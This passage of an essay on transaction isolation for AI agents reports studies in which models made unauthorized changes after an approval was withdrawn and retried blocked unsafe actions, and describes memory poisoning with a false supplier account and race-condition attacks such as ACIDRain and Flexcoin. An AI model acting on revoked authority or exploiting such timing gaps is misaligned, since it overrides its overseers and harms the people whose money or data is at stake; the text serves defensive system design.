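The difficulty arises with only two agents. The trip agent reads the budget and then stops responding. The meetings agent reads the same budget, changes it and asks to commit. The system can't tell whether the trip agent has crashed or is just slow. If it makes the meetings agent wait, that agent may wait forever. If it lets the meetings agent commit and the trip agent then returns with a change of its own, it has to abort the trip agent because that agent's read is out of date. The same thing can happen on every retry, so the trip agent may never commit.

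Replacing opacity with strict serializability doesn't avoid the impossibility. Strict serializability requires transactions to appear to run one at a time, in an order where a transaction that finished before another began comes first. The impossibility holds for any guarantee at least that strong, even if the system has to ensure progress only for two working processes and for any process that runs alone.

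A single lock with a fair queue provides both guarantees if no process fails. Another option is to guarantee only global progress, which means that some working process always finishes, but a fast agent could then starve a slow one indefinitely. CoAgent allows waiting instead, so one agent that never finishes can block all the payments behind it.

The theorem concerns endless runs with the worst possible timing, so it doesn't imply that agents will often starve. It still matters more for agents than for most programs, because an agent that waits a day for approval can look just like one that has crashed. A time limit lets the other agents continue, but it treats a slow agent as if it had crashed.

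### The best case for isolation as protection

Safety in the everyday sense depends on which harms a guarantee prevents. The best argument for isolation is that it works whatever the model outputs. The isolation check runs in ordinary code, engineers can test it against recorded histories, and a mistake it catches before commit stays in the agent's own workspace.

Experiments support not relying on the model to avoid unsafe actions. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and counted how often small open models retried them. When the notice reported only a version change and the model saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried after 48.2 percent of blocks. When the notice included the failed condition and its current value, they retried after 1.6 percent. The guard still has to stop those remaining retries. The models' stated confidence was little better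 than chance at separating safe actions from unsafe ones.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) also tested larger models in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. The prompt allowed a change only while an approval and the conditions behind it held. After the agent began preparing or writing its change, the environment withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorized change.

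| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the runs. The first column mostly measures missing information, because the agents' tools couldn't reveal many of the changes. But even in the 14 cases where those tools could have revealed the change, the four models with complete results each made 8 to 13 unauthorized changes.

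A check at the moment of writing let no unauthorized change through, but this was guaranteed because the check and the scoring used the same rule. The more useful finding is that the most capable models nearly always complied when they received a notice. But a notice can't help if the approval disappears after the agent last looks.

### What a clean commit lets through

Serializability can't prevent a mistake that an agent would also have made working alone. Suppose a traveller asks for a flight to Vienna, Virginia, and the agent books one to Vienna, Austria. Its reads were current and its writes conflicted with nothing, so the booking commits and serializability holds, even though the destination is wrong. Preventing this mistake requires checking the content of the booking, as in the Atomix tests.

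A false memory can pass just as easily. If an attacker plants a record with a false bank account number for a supplier, and nothing contradicts it, every agent will read that number at every isolation level. MemTX's evidence check doesn't always help, because it exempts the most authoritative sources from its confidence threshold. Li and colleagues count user input and highly trusted tool feeds among these sources, so an attacker who controls such a feed passes the check.

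Mislabelled tools, like the email tool in one of the Atomix tests, and untracked reads both break the assumptions behind the guarantee. Some reads can't be logged at all. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) requires everything an agent is shown to pass through a trusted recorder, but its guarantee excludes what the model remembers from training. If an agent relies on a visa rule it learned in training, the system has no record of the read and can't check whether the rule has changed.

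### Attackers choose the timing

Failure rates from ordinary use reveal little about attacks, because an attacker can deliberately cause a sequence of events that would otherwise be rare. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) studies such attacks on web applications. In its simplest example, an account holds 100 dollars, and the program checks the balance before each withdrawal. Two simultaneous requests for 99 dollars can both pass the check, letting the attacker withdraw 198 dollars.

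This method destroyed Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, in March 2014. The attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests, overdrew one account after another, and took all the coins stored on the exchange.

Warszawski and Bailis examined 12 popular online-shop programs, which ran on about two million websites, and confirmed 22 vulnerabilities. In three, a customer could buy one gift card and spend it any number of times by sending several checkout requests at once. An attacker needed only the requests that any customer can make.

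Only five of the vulnerabilities came from a weak isolation level. The other 17 remained even at the strongest level the databases offered, because the programs hadn't put all the related reads and writes in one transaction. A database can't protect a check and a purchase as a unit if the program runs them in separate transactions.

Agent tools can easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a tool server runs every call as its own serializable transaction. The agent reads the budget in one call, reasons for two minutes, and spends the money in another. Each call is isolated, but the budget can still change between them. An attacker would probably need far fewer attempts than against a web shop, where the gap is usually a fraction of a second. Web developers haven't solved the problem either, and Chen, Kwon and Lee's *RACEDB* still describes these races as a significant threat.

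### Secrets that leak through aborts

Strong isolation can also reveal information. *Safe Serializable Secure Scheduling* (Sheff, Magrino et al., 2016) describes two hospital employees. Patsy checks each patient's HIV status and reads the address only if the patient is positive. Mallory may change addresses but must not learn anyone's diagnosis. If Mallory changes an address while Patsy is reading it, the database may abort Mallory's transaction, which reveals to Mallory that the patient has HIV.

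In a 90-minute demonstration, Mallory received an abort about every 20 seconds. The conditions favoured the attack, since Patsy kept rereading one patient's record and the researchers tuned the timing to make conflicts likely. This shows that the leak can occur, but not how fast information would leak in a real hospital. The researchers fixed the leak by having Patsy read every patient's address, whatever the diagnosis, so that conflicts no longer depended on the diagnosis.

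No isolation level rules out this leak, because an isolation level judges one history at a time. A history in which Mallory's transaction aborts is legal, and so is one in which it commits. To find the leak, we have to compare what Mallory sees when the patient has HIV with what Mallory sees when the patient doesn't. Let S and S' be two starting states, E and E' the runs that follow, and ≈ mean "looks the same to Mallory". Sheff and colleagues require that

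`if S ≈ S' and inputs(E) ≈ inputs(E'), then E ≈ E'`

If two runs have the same transaction start times and network delays and differ only in the diagnosis, Mallory must see the same thing in both. This requirement is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs rather than of a single run. An auditor with one complete log can find every aborted read in it, but can't tell from that log alone whether the aborts gave away a secret.

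Serializability and secrecy can also be incompatible. Sheff and colleagues prove this with an example in which two customers each move a job from one cloud company to another. Serializability requires both companies to record the two moves in the same order. But the customers' messages may reach the companies in different orders, and the companies can't agree on one order without revealing something about their business to each other. The proof assumes that there is no trusted third party and leaves open whether some unknown cryptographic method could help.

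Both guarantees are possible if each transaction's steps follow a single sequence and each step is allowed to influence all the later ones. In practice, this means reading less sensitive information before more sensitive information. An agent could follow that rule for a planned task, but the rule may be hard to follow if the agent decides what to read as it goes.

More detailed notices can make the leak worse. A bare abort reveals at most one bit, while CoAgent's notices include the new value, and Yang and colleagues recommend telling an aborted agent what changed. This is probably harmless if all the agents work for one traveller, but if two companies' agents share a hotel's booking system, a detailed notice could reveal to one company where the other's staff are staying. The system should therefore apply the same access rules to notices as to the data.

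### Checking authority and evidence at commit

Isolation levels also leave out permission. Suppose an agent prepares a software release, and a manager then revokes the only approval for it. The software hasn't changed, so a version check passes and the release goes out. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization to prevent this. At the moment of the write, the system must find at least one complete justification, which has five parts:

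- a live approval that covers the exact action;
- current facts, such as the version of the item that the approval was for;
- completion of any steps that had to come first;
- a match between the approved action and the requested one;
- a branch of work that nobody has cancelled.

All five have to come from the same justification. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a ticket. Somebody updates the ticket to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for that version and then revokes it. Approval 3 is still live, and version 8 is current, so a system that checks these facts separately could combine them and allow the change. Yet no live approval covers version 8. The rule has to be

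`there is a justification J such that every check passes for J`

and not

`for every check, there is some justification that passes it`

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products. In five cases, an approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it. In one of these, the product ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12 cases, nothing changed between approval and execution, so isolation couldn't have prevented them. For example, the text displayed for one command left out some of its arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, so the collection doesn't show how common such flaws are.

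Permission is hardest to check when one service manages it and another stores the data. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, checking permission in a separate step before the write left 9.1 percent of writes unsafe. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation, which the approval service issues for one exact action and which expires after a set time. In tests, checking the justification, issuing the reservation and using it typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds in total. But a reservation can remain usable until it expires even if the permission has been revoked, so it guarantees only that the permission was valid recently. When 16 workers competed for one item, only one succeeded each time, because the first write made the other 15 reservations out of date.

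He and Yu extend the idea to everything the agent was shown. Their "cognitive serializability" requires a single moment when all the recorded data, evidence, policies and approvals behind an action are still unchanged, and requires them to stay unchanged until the commit is permanent. The system also has to distinguish a document's content from its status. A supplier's certificate can remain byte-for-byte identical after the issuer revokes it, so checking only the file would miss the revocation.

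A weaker version allows the inputs to change if the action is still acceptable under all the current values together. Suppose an agent wants to spend 600 euros when the limit is 1,500 and other agents have spent 500. If the others' spending rises to 800, the total is 1,400, which is still allowed. If the limit falls to 1,200 instead, the total of 1,100 is also allowed. If both change, the total is 1,400 and the limit is 1,200, so the system must refuse, even though each change would pass if checked against the old value of the other.

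He and Yu's prototype prevented every anomaly they introduced in 28 test histories and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commit. These tests show that the program follows its own rules, but not that outside services would cooperate. An issuer might have to promise not to revoke a certificate until another party's commit is complete. If the outcome is unclear, the issuer has to keep that promise indefinitely. He and Yu accept this as a loss of progress rather than of safety, but few issuers are likely to agree to it for a routine purchase.

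Neither proposal checks the agent's reasoning, so an agent with a valid approval and accurate documents can still order the wrong part if the approval covers that order.

### What a usable guarantee must declare

A vendor that calls an agent platform "serializable" leaves out most of what its customers need to know. Santos-Grueiro does better by listing the components that must be trusted for the guarantee to hold and the cases it excludes, such as dishonest approval services, facts missing from the policy, actions that bypass the check and information that has already leaked. A full declaration for the two agents sharing a travel budget might look like this.

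| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which steps form one transaction, and which systems it covers | Everything from the first budget check to the last purchase, in the budget database and the payment queue |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the guarantee to hold | Every payment goes through the queue, every tool has the right label, and the system records every budget read |
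| Observers | Who sees what, and when | The meetings agent sees committed balances, the monitor sees pending purchases, and the two agents have no secrets from each other |
| Excluded effects | What can still go wrong | The hotel sees refundable bookings at once, and a trip to the wrong city can still commit |
| Progress | What happens when an agent stalls | A purchase that has waited 24 hours for approval loses its claim on the budget |

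The scope of the guarantee needs particular care, because 17 of the 22 shop vulnerabilities came from choosing the wrong scope. Making each tool call serializable doesn't protect the budget while the agent is thinking between calls, but making each trip serializable does.

Each assumption should also come with a test. To test whether every payment goes through the queue, an engineer can give an agent a second payment tool that bypasses it and see whether the system blocks the call. To test how the system handles stalled agents, the engineer can stop an agent halfway through a purchase and measure how long the other agent waits.
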